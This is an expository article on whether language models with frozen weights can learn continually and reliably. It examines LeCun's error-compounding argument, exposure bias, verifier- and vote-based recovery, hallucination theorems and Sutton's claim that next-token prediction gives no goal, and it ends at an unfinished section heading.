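# Whether Language Models with Frozen Weights Can Learn Continually and Reliably

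## How language models are trained, frozen and used

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A developer trains the network on an enormous amount of text, then refines it with examples and rewards. After that, the network's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, whatever users tell it.

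People and animals learn throughout their lives, and several prominent researchers think a system that stops learning can never match them. Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes have argued, on different grounds, that language models of the current kind cannot be made to learn reliably from experience and that AI needs a new paradigm. Their opponents reply that each limit on these models comes from a design choice that could be changed. The two sides disagree partly about facts and in fair part about what "learn" and "cannot" mean.

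### Predicting one token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens available to it. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal mathematical description of this step. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Such a model is called autoregressive because each new token depends on the tokens before it, including those the model produced.

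The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the network's weights. A weight, or parameter, is a number that sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the outputs become useful, as the news outlet Transformer explains in its January 2026 overview, *Teaching AI to learn*. In papers, θ usually stands for all the weights together.

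The mathematics behind token-by-token generation is the chain rule of probability. For a sequence of n tokens,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

or, more compactly, the product over t of P(xₜ | x before t). The vertical bar means "given". Take the three-token sequence "dogs chase cats". Suppose that a text opens with "dogs" with probability 0.01, that "chase" follows "dogs" with probability 0.05, and that "cats" follows "dogs chase" with probability 0.2. The whole sequence then has probability 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001.

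This works for every sequence because a conditional probability is a ratio. P(chase | dogs) is P(dogs chase) divided by P(dogs), and P(cats | dogs chase) is P(dogs chase cats) divided by P(dogs chase). When P(dogs) is multiplied by these two ratios, everything cancels except P(dogs chase cats). The cancellation doesn't depend on how anyone composed the text. Even if a poet chooses the rhyme first and writes the line backwards from it, each word still has a definite probability given the words before it.

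The token-by-token form can represent any distribution over sequences. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) states this as its first fact, and adds that sampling token by token from the correct conditional probabilities gives the same results as sampling whole sequences, provided the predictor is expressive enough and has enough context, memory and computation. The chain rule guarantees that the correct conditional probabilities exist, but not that a finite network can compute them or that training will find them. Producing output one token at a time is therefore not enough to support an objection to autoregressive models. The objection has to be about learning (training fails to produce good conditionals) or about use (something goes wrong when a finite, imperfect network runs on its own output).

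### Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Training comes in stages, and all of them change the weights. Pre-training is by far the largest. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives its objective as maximising the expected value of

Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x before t)

over a huge and varied collection of text. In practice, the network reads "dogs chase", assigns a probability to each possible next token, and then meets the token that the text really contains. If that token is "cats" and the network gave it 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.6; had the network given it 0.6, the loss would have been about 0.5. The training program nudges the weights in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection.

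A difference between training and use matters a good deal to the sceptics. During training, the network always predicts from the real text, a practice called teacher forcing. If the real text is "dogs chase cats" and the network would have guessed "birds" after "dogs chase", the next prediction still starts from "dogs chase cats". Chen (2026) points out in *How Generative Models Generate* that a model in use conditions on tokens it generated earlier.

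Pre-training yields a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Many developers now add a stage called "midtraining" before they teach the model to follow instructions. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip company NVIDIA midtrains models on hundreds of billions of tokens of software-engineering material, such as code repositories, commit histories and build logs, with a small share of records of AI agents at work. NVIDIA's team adds this stage because ordinary pre-training uses short stretches of text and includes almost no interaction between an agent and its surroundings.

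Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects demonstrations, each a request x paired with a good response y, and trains the network to assign high probability to the tokens of y given x. The loss is the same as in pre-training, but the dataset is far smaller. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as mostly drawing out and formatting abilities that the base model already has. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning are both imitation learning, since in each the network learns to reproduce what someone else wrote.

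In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and a scoring procedure gives each a reward R. The reward may represent human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. Training raises the expected reward over the model's outputs, which makes high-scoring responses more probable. Because the model is not copying recorded answers, it can come to favour a solution that nobody demonstrated.

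Developers often run these stages more than once. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this part of training, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 in four steps: fine-tuning on a small set of worked solutions, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning again on the best outputs of the resulting model, and more reinforcement learning. A model like R1 has therefore learned from the results of its own attempts at tasks its developer chose before any customer uses it.

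### Freezing and deployment

After training, the weights stop changing. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, call a model with fixed parameters a snapshot of the world at the point of training. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant. The assistant finished training in January, so its weights hold nothing about a software library released in March. A user can correct the same mistake a hundred times without changing the weights. The developer may later collect such corrections and train a second version on them, which adds what users taught to the weights all at once, and then test and release that version.

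Developers have reasons to keep training and use separate, including safety testing, but a model's weights may stay frozen for only a few hours. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its Composer model on customers' interactions with it. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* reports a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) every five hours, and the weights stay fixed between checkpoints. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, a former student of Sutton's who has founded a company with him, accepts Cursor's models as examples of continual learning. But he calls the method very inefficient, because each update pools data from a great many people and no single user can teach the model something of their own.

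### What can change during use

A language model assigns each possible next token a probability, P_θ(next token | context), where θ stands for the model's weights. Freezing the model keeps θ constant, but the context can still change, and a different context gives different probabilities.

The context window is the text that a model can read at once when producing its next token: the user's request, any documents supplied, the conversation so far and the model's own output. Suppose a user writes that "to blick" means to fold a sheet of paper twice, and then asks for instructions on blicking a letter. A good model will give sensible instructions, even though the word was not in its training data. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by the text in the window, with no change to the weights. If the user opens a new conversation without the definition, the model will have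 no information about what the word means. OpenAI first demonstrated in-context learning in 2020 with its model GPT-3, according to Transformer, and by January 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens.

External memory gets around that last problem. Software can save notes, files or whole conversations outside the model, search them later and paste the relevant passages into the context window. A chatbot that greets a returning user by name has usually received the name this way. Retrieval-augmented generation works on the same principle, with a program looking up documents and adding them to the context before the model answers. Stored notes can outlast any conversation and grow without limit, but they affect the model only when they re-enter the context window as text, which the network has to interpret with the weights it already has. One of the main questions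 in the dispute is whether this is enough for continual, reliable learning.

### What "continual learning" means

Researchers disagree on whether a model with frozen weights is learning when it saves notes and uses them later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights and explicitly excludes memory and retrieval. Sutton takes a similar view. When an interviewer on the Sequoia podcast objected that AI assistants form memories about her and learn in context, he answered, "Their weights never change."

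Others define continual learning by its results. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the field, defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines it as growing competence in a changing world, and compares methods under a protocol that permits any kind of update between stages, including new weights, an edited prompt or a note in an external memory. In this broad sense of continual learning, any lasting gain by the whole system counts, wherever the system stores it.

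A gain counts only if it lasts, and the same paper measures this with a grid of scores from testing the system on every task after every stage. Backward transfer is the average change in scores on earlier tasks from just after the system learned each one to the end of the sequence. Forward transfer is the average improvement on tasks the system has not trained on yet. Suppose a model scores 70% on financial questions just after learning finance, and 50% after then learning biology. Its backward transfer is minus 20 points, which means it has forgotten some of what it learned about finance. If learning finance had raised its biology score from 30% to 35% before any biology training, its forward transfer would be plus 5 points.

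In the demanding sense, continual learning must be open-ended as well as lasting. In this debate, open-ended learning means that new concepts and skills build on earlier ones with no fixed ceiling. (Some researchers use the phrase differently, as in *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, where it refers to systems that invent their own challenges.) *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who has mastered several hundred concepts, learns the next one faster, and may understand some of the old ones better as a result. The paper identifies this cumulative learning as the weakest point of current language models.

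A customer-service model that keeps a file of each client's preferences, and uses it well, learns continually in the broad sense. It might do so for years without acquiring a concept that was missing from its training data. Success in the broad sense is therefore little evidence of open-ended learning, which is the more demanding sense. Memory could still be useful even if open-ended learning were out of reach.

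### What "reliable" means

Reliability means staying correct across long tasks and repeated attempts, which average accuracy does not measure. Suppose two systems each score 90% on a set of tasks. The first solves the same 90% of tasks every time and fails the rest. The second has an independent 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If each system attempts every task eight times, and only tasks with eight successes count, the first still scores 90%, but the second scores about 43% (0.9⁸). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calls this stricter test "all-of-k", where k is the number of trials, and also considers whether each trial left files and records in the correct state without side effects.

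A reliable system must be correct as well as consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as succeeding or failing in the same way on repeated attempts, so a system that always fails is perfectly consistent. A reliable system must also stay correct when someone rephrases the request or a tool fails. Reliability is harder to achieve on long tasks, because a task of several hundred steps can go wrong at any of them.

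A system can be reliable without learning anything, as a pocket calculator is, or learn and still be erratic. In some cases, though, failing to learn makes a system unreliable, as when a coding assistant repeats a mistake after a hundred corrections.

### Three readings of "cannot in principle"

When someone says that language models cannot in principle learn continually, the sentence can mean at least three things.

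- **The weights alone.** A network whose weights never change does not store anything new in its weights. This is true by definition. It follows from the word "frozen", and no experiment could overturn it. It also settles very little, since nobody deploys weights without a context.
- **The frozen system.** A model with fixed weights cannot learn continually even with a long context window, external memory and software to manage them. This is a substantive claim, and a strong one. To support it, someone has to show what the context window cannot carry, or what a fixed network cannot do with the text it finds there.
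- **The whole family.** No autoregressive language model can become a reliable continual learner, even if its developer keeps updating the weights. This is the claim that would justify calling for a new paradigm. It also depends on what belongs to the family. Chen stresses that autoregression is a way of modelling probabilities and ties nobody to one kind of network, and engineers have built autoregressive models out of several quite different architectures.

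"The weights never change" is a fact about the weights alone, but people regularly treat it as proof of something about the frozen system or the whole family. We need to know which of these a sceptical claim is about before we can test it against evidence.

LeCun's best-known argument, as Bachmann and Nagarajan report it, is that small errors in token-by-token output compound until long answers almost certainly go wrong. This argument about reliability applies to all models that generate text this way, whether or not their weights are frozen, because updating the weights would help only if it brought the error rate close to zero. Bachmann and Nagarajan object instead that teacher forcing can fail to produce an accurate predictor on tasks that require looking ahead. A different training objective might solve this problem.

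Sutton makes two further claims about language models in general in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says that next-token prediction gives a model no goal, and therefore no feedback about whether what it said was right. He also says that language models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and so have no real model of the world. Patel summarizes Sutton's position as saying that language models cannot learn on the job at any scale, so continual learning will need a new architecture.

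Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that real understanding has to be in the weights, and that no text in the context window can replace it. His argument applies only to language models with frozen weights, and he treats schemes that keep retraining the model as a separate question.

On the Sequoia podcast, Sutton and Javed say that the world is far too complex for any system to learn in advance, and that the standard training algorithms destroy old knowledge when they update a network from a single stream of experience. Javed thinks language models could learn continually if developers trained new ones from scratch with better algorithms, so his objection is to the current algorithms rather than to models that work token by token.

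On the other side, Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying there is some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems. In the same article, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI goes further and expects that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, without a new paradigm.

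## Whether errors must accumulate in token-by-token output

LeCun argues, in one line of algebra, that small errors compound in token-by-token output. The algebra is correct, but whether it describes real systems depends on how their errors behave.

### LeCun's formula

LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, the slides for a seminar at New York University, draws a tree of all possible token sequences. One part of the tree contains the correct answers. LeCun assumes that each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside that part, and his formula treats any such step as final. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

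P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, a two-token answer is correct 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99), and a 69-token answer is correct half the time. Longer answers need much lower error rates. (A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words.)

| Error rate per token | Length at which half of answers are correct | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 tokens | 0.004% | practically 0% |
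| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 tokens | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 69,314 tokens | 99% | 90% |

LeCun concludes that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Even taken at face value, the formula is less damning than that. Each row of the table has a tenth of the error rate of the row above, and answers can be ten times as long for the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the longest task that a model completes with probability s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

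H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a minor improvement on a test of short questions, but it raises H from 69 steps to 693 when s is one half. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, suspects that leading AI companies have coped this way, using data and computing power to lower the error rate until the usable length exceeds what their customers need. On that view, the probability of a correct output still decays with length, but it stays high enough at the lengths customers use.

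The formula also applies to processes other than token generation. A clerk who adds up 1,000 figures, with a 0.1% chance of error on each, and never checks the work will get the right total only about 37% of the time. LeCun's own alternative to language models also works in steps. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, describes a planner that applies its world model "auto-regressively", feeding each predicted state into the next prediction, so errors could compound there as well.

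LeCun has attached different caveats to the formula over time. His Harvard slides (LeCun, 2024) present it without mentioning independence. In a podcast interview from the same year, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". His 2025 slide mentions that assumption in brackets. His 2026 slides omit the formula and base the argument on planning and on predicting the consequences of actions.

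*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the claim that errors compound exponentially: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent of each other, and the model cannot recover from any error. Dropping any one of these assumptions changes the model's predicted reliability, but does not always raise it.

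### Some tokens carry more risk than others

One version of the formula holds whatever the errors are like. Let eₜ be the probability that token t takes the answer outside the correct part of the tree, given that all the earlier tokens stayed inside. By the chain rule,

P(correct) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

LeCun's formula is the special case in which every eₜ is the same. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a hundredth of itself with each token, because the text so far narrows down what can sensibly follow. The chance of a correct answer then levels off at about 37% as the answer gets longer. Whether long answers are almost certain to contain an error therefore depends on whether the risk per token falls, and how fast.

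Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most of the risk sits in a few "key tokens", such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland", a model is far more likely to go wrong at "Canberra" than at "of" or "which". Their formula has two error rates, one for k key tokens and one for all the others:

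P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest are always right, the answer is correct about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If every token had a 1% error rate, that would fall to 0.004%. The other 980 tokens still need very low error rates, since an error rate of even one in 10,000 for each of them would reduce the 82% to 74%.

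The reliability of long answers depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with length. If k stops growing, as it would if even a book rested on a limited number of decisions, reliability stops falling. If k grows with the square root of the length, a 10,000-token answer has 100 key tokens and succeeds 37% of the time. But if key tokens make up a fixed share of the text, reliability again decays exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement by other researchers that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. At that share, a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens and succeeds 40% of the time, while a 10,000-token answer almost never succeeds.

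Arbuzov and colleagues assume that k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the text. Yet they also describe the share of key tokens as "small and stable", which would make k grow in proportion to length. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark. Their model shows how LeCun's formula could fail, but not how far it does so in practice.

Errors may also depend on the number of reasoning steps that build on one another, rather than on the number of tokens. Miranda points to a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, which LeCun cites on his own slide, as evidence that accuracy collapses as the number of these steps grows. A short piece of algebra can have a dozen such steps, while a long shopping list has almost none despite its many tokens.

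### When one error leads to another

Errors that come in clusters can make long answers more reliable than the formula predicts, because more of the errors fall in the same answers. Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of tokens on average and writes answers of 100 tokens. If the risk is the same for every question, 37% of its answers are free of errors. If half the questions carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk per token, the average is still 1%, but 57% of answers are free of errors.

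Dependence between errors can also do harm if one mistake makes the next more likely. There is good reason to expect this, because teacher forcing never trains a model to continue from its own mistakes. Researchers call this gap exposure bias.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) treats a language model as an imitation learner to bound how much its errors can accumulate. If the model's average error per token is ε when it continues human text, its total error over T tokens of its own text lies between Tε and T²ε. The total is Tε if errors don't accumulate, and T²ε in the worst case, where the model has up to T chances to slip and each slip spoils up to T tokens. With ε at 0.001 and T at 500, the total error is between 0.5 and 250.

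They then measured the accumulation in a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The model continued 20,000 Wikipedia article openings, extending each from 50 tokens to 512. The researchers used a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same kind of text, as a stand-in for ideal predictions. The total error grew almost with the square of the length. It was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation when the model always chose the most likely token, and 39% higher when the model sampled from its probabilities.

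The experiment showed exposure bias in GPT-2, an early model. However, it measured departures from another small model's probabilities rather than false statements. GPT-2 had also never trained on its own output, as models do in reinforcement learning.

Sinha and colleagues tested more recent models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model in this test, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

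A constant error rate does not explain this pattern, because accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history, giving models either a record of perfect answers or one with a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect when the history was clean but still did worse when it was full of errors. The researchers attribute this to training models to produce likely continuations, which leads them to follow a run of mistakes with more mistakes.

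This is worse than LeCun's formula, since the error rate climbs as the text gets longer, but it can be fixed. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering did equally well at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a pattern, or that the models may have benefited from starting their reasoning afresh at each turn. The second explanation has some support, because models that do not reason in writing also improved when the researchers deleted old turns from their context. In both cases the models still produced one token at a time, with frozen weights.

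### Recovering from mistakes

The formula's most important assumption is that errors cannot be corrected later. Real text often contains both a mistake and its correction, as in "The answer is 42. No, I forgot to carry the one, so it is 52." The final answer is right even though the first sentence is wrong.

A simple model with two states shows how much this matters. While the text is on track, each token has a probability e of knocking it off. While it is off track, each token has a probability r of bringing it back. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance. If the text is on track for a share q of the time, then q × e = (1 − q) × r, which gives

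q = r / (e + r)

With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 10%, the text is on track about 91% of the time, and this figure no longer depends on length. If r is zero, the text never recovers from an error and the model reduces to LeCun's formula. After 1,000 tokens, the text is more than 20,000 times as likely to be on track with the 10% recovery rate as with no recovery, at the same error rate.

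The 91% is the chance that a model is on track at a given moment, such as when it writes its final answer. The chance that it never went off track is as small as before. Recovery therefore helps with a maths problem, where only the result counts, but not with an AI agent that has already sent the wrong email or deleted the wrong file. The recovery rate could also fall as the text gets longer, if the model builds more and more on an early mistake.

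Written reasoning allows a direct test because it makes the output longer. If errors were final and their rate constant, a model that wrote 2,000 tokens of working before its answer should do worse than one that answered straight away. Sinha and colleagues found the reverse when they gave models many words in a single turn of their running-total task. DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words per turn when it answered directly, while R1, its reasoning version, handled over 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176 while still giving the right total at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Putting GPT-5's result into LeCun's formula gives an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps, and each step may take several tokens.

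Those were the leading models of 2025, and the task is artificial. An agent working on a real project can go wrong in many more ways than a model adding numbers. But the result rules out the simple prediction that accuracy falls as a model produces more tokens.

Some researchers accept LeCun's diagnosis but try to fix the problem while keeping token-by-token output. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, state that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself, and they trained small models with a procedure that lets them do something close to that. The procedure divides the output into segments and measures how uncertain the model's predictions were in each. If the uncertainty in a segment is too high, the procedure deletes it and the model rewrites it from the same starting point. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students,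 an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 44.8% over 32 attempts, a modest gain over the 41.4% achieved with the best rival training method. Because the procedure looks for uncertainty, it will miss mistakes that the model makes with confidence.

### Checking and voting

Recovery is much more dependable when something outside the model can detect the mistake. Suppose a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, a perfect verifier checks every step, and the model has three independent tries at each step. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which happens once in a million steps, so a task of 10,000 steps succeeds about 99% of the time. Without the verifier, the chance of success would be effectively zero.

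Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a verifier, rather than between autoregressive models and some other kind. But real systems fall short of the ideal in two ways.

- **Verifiers miss things.** A test suite that overlooks one bad step in twenty lets through about five errors in 10,000 steps, and the whole task then succeeds less than 1% of the time.
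- **Tries are not independent.** Suppose that one step in 1,000 rests on a misunderstanding that the model repeats on every try. A 10,000-step task has about ten such steps, and extra attempts do nothing for them.

Many tasks have no verifier. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting instead. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. According to earlier work they cite, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks when they wrote out all the moves in one go, but their success rate dropped to zero beyond that.

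Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system asked for the same move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single vote is correct with probability p and the required lead is k votes, the correct answer wins with probability

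1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

This assumes that votes are independent and that there is only one rival answer. If p is 99.9% and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in a billion steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. The system made more than one million moves, all without an error.

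Errors were not fully independent here either. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. Initially, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than chance would explain. The researchers then discarded any reply that was very long or badly formatted, since both were signs that the model had become confused.

The result refutes the idea that a system built from autoregressive models must go wrong somewhere in a million steps, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers supplied the strategy, every position fits into a few lines of text, and each move has one right answer that the model usually finds. Each call started with a short, clean context, so there was no long text in which errors could build up. Research and management rarely divide into steps like these. Meyerson and colleagues set out to test whether models can carry out a plan, and they leave the question of devising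 one to others.

### Long proofs that a computer has checked

Stronger evidence comes from mathematics, where AI systems have had to find the plan as well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions two computer-checked results from autumn 2026. One is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The other is Levent Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

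A single error invalidates a formal proof, just as it does an answer in LeCun's tree. The proof checker Lean, which verified the Riemann result, examines every inference and rejects any proof with an invalid step. If long outputs from autoregressive models were almost certain to contain an uncorrected error, systems built on them could not produce such proofs.

These proofs are evidence that models can recover from errors when a good verifier is available. They do not show the error rate per token, because agents can submit a step, read the error message and retry any number of times, and only the version that passes ends up in the finished proof. Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches what people meant to prove, so if somebody writes the theorem down wrongly, it will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

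LeCun could reply that a model with a proof checker and many attempts is the "major redesign" he calls for in his slide. The disagreement would then be mostly about what counts as a major redesign. An autoregressive language model still writes the mathematics, and his argument was supposed to show that such a model could not be the basis of a reliable system. Where no verifier exists, as with a historical essay or a business strategy, the proofs are much weaker evidence that a system built on such a model can be reliable.

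### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. In the Fridman interview, LeCun blamed hallucinations on errors that accumulate from token to token. Other researchers have tried to prove that hallucination is inevitable for reasons that do not depend on the length of the answer.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses diagonalization, the method by which Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Every computer program is a finite string of symbols, so one can in principle list all possible language models, as well as all possible prompts. The proof then defines the correct answer to each prompt as one that differs from the answer given by the model with the same number. If model 1 answers "yes" to prompt 1, the correct answer is "no". If model 2 answers "no" to prompt 2, the correct answer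 is "yes". Continuing this way down the list ensures that every model gets at least one answer wrong.

A small change makes each model fail on infinitely many prompts. The correct answer to prompt 5 becomes one that none of the first five models gives, and the same rule applies to every other prompt. Model 1 is then wrong on every prompt, model 2 is wrong from prompt 2 onwards, and so on. The paper extends the result to all computable language models.

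The theorem is too general to support the case for a new paradigm. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the argument holds for any architecture and any training procedure, because the list contains every state of every model. A model that continually updates its weights appears in the list once for each state it passes through. LeCun's planner would also be in the list, and so would a human brain if a computer could simulate it.

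The theorem also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about things people ask. A model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still be wrong very rarely. For example, a program that fails only on powers of ten fails infinitely often, but it fails on only seven of the whole numbers from one to a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title. The proof also defines the correct answers solely to contradict the models on its list, and it counts even "I don't know" as a hallucination if the assigned answer is different.

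A statistical argument addresses more directly the hallucinations that users encounter. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derived a minimum rate of hallucination for models whose probabilities match real frequencies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended that result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

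Their proof compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and the other half are random errors. Any language model can take this test, by counting a statement as true if it gives that statement a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × (error on the true-or-false test) − (true statements ÷ false statements) − δ

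where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and is usually small after pre-training. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is about 0.3%. If a model misjudges 10% of the statements in the test, then close to 20% of the birthdays it states must be wrong.

How many birthdays a base model gets wrong depends on how often they appear in the training text. No pattern links a name to a date, so the model must have seen the birthday to know it. If many birthdays appear only once, many others are probably missing from the text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

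These errors come from fitting a model to text that contains facts without a pattern, not from predicting the next token. Kalai and colleagues remark that, statistically, writing one word at a time matters no more for a language model than speaking one word at a time does for a person. Continual learning could reduce these errors, since a model that learned a missing birthday from a user's correction would no longer have to guess it.

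A finished model need not hallucinate, since one that answers "I don't know" to everything never does. The bound applies to base models because pre-training pushes them to match the whole distribution of human text. Later training can teach them to abstain, but according to Kalai and colleagues, it often teaches them to guess instead because of the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8 points, and the model would do better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring in this way because they doubt that a few separate tests for hallucination would be enough.

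### Getting easy questions right every time

By late 2026 the leading models could contribute to famous theorems and still fail questions that most people answer in a minute. Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group test the same skill with different names, layouts or details. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

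The researchers looked for questions that are easy for people and hard for models. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong in four tries, and at least three of four people got it right. They then put all 544 questions to 18 models, most of them newer, six times each and without tools.

The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure counts a group of four questions only if the model answers each one correctly four times, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure the same models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models dropped much more. One solved nearly every group at least once but only 19% of them consistently.

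If a model with a 3% error rate made its errors independently, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure of 86% means that the errors cluster in certain groups of questions, while the models answer most other groups without error. This helps anyone who can tell in advance which tasks are safe. The comparison with people needs some care because they answered 91% of the original questions correctly, below the models' score on a single try, and Kelly and colleagues did not test whether one person would give the same answer several times.

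Compounding is a poor explanation for most of these failures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that miscounts four mugs has misread its input, and reasoning more carefully from the wrong count will not correct it. Voting would correct an occasional miscount, but if the model misreads the same picture most of the time, voting would produce the wrong number.

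## Whether next-token prediction leaves a model without goals or feedback

In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that language models cannot learn from experience because nothing in their design lets them find out whether they did well. This objection is separate from the concern about accumulating errors, since it would apply even to a model that made no errors.

### Sutton's argument

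Put in order, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A system that learns while in use needs some signal of what was right.
2. Such a signal requires a goal, because without a goal no action is better than any other.
3. Predicting human text does not give a model a goal.
4. A language model therefore has nothing to learn from while in use.

A chess program gets feedback on which of its moves were good because each game ends in a result. A chatbot that suggests a birthday present rarely gets feedback on whether the present was a success, and its training text showed only what people tend to suggest.

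Sutton also considers feedback without reward, in which a system compares its prediction of what will happen next with what does happen. He thinks language models lack this too, because they predict what a person would say rather than how the world will respond. If a user's reply is unexpected, the model does not change. Sutton calls this a lack of surprise, using "surprise" to mean an adjustment that a system makes when its prediction fails.

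### Patel's replies and Sutton's answers

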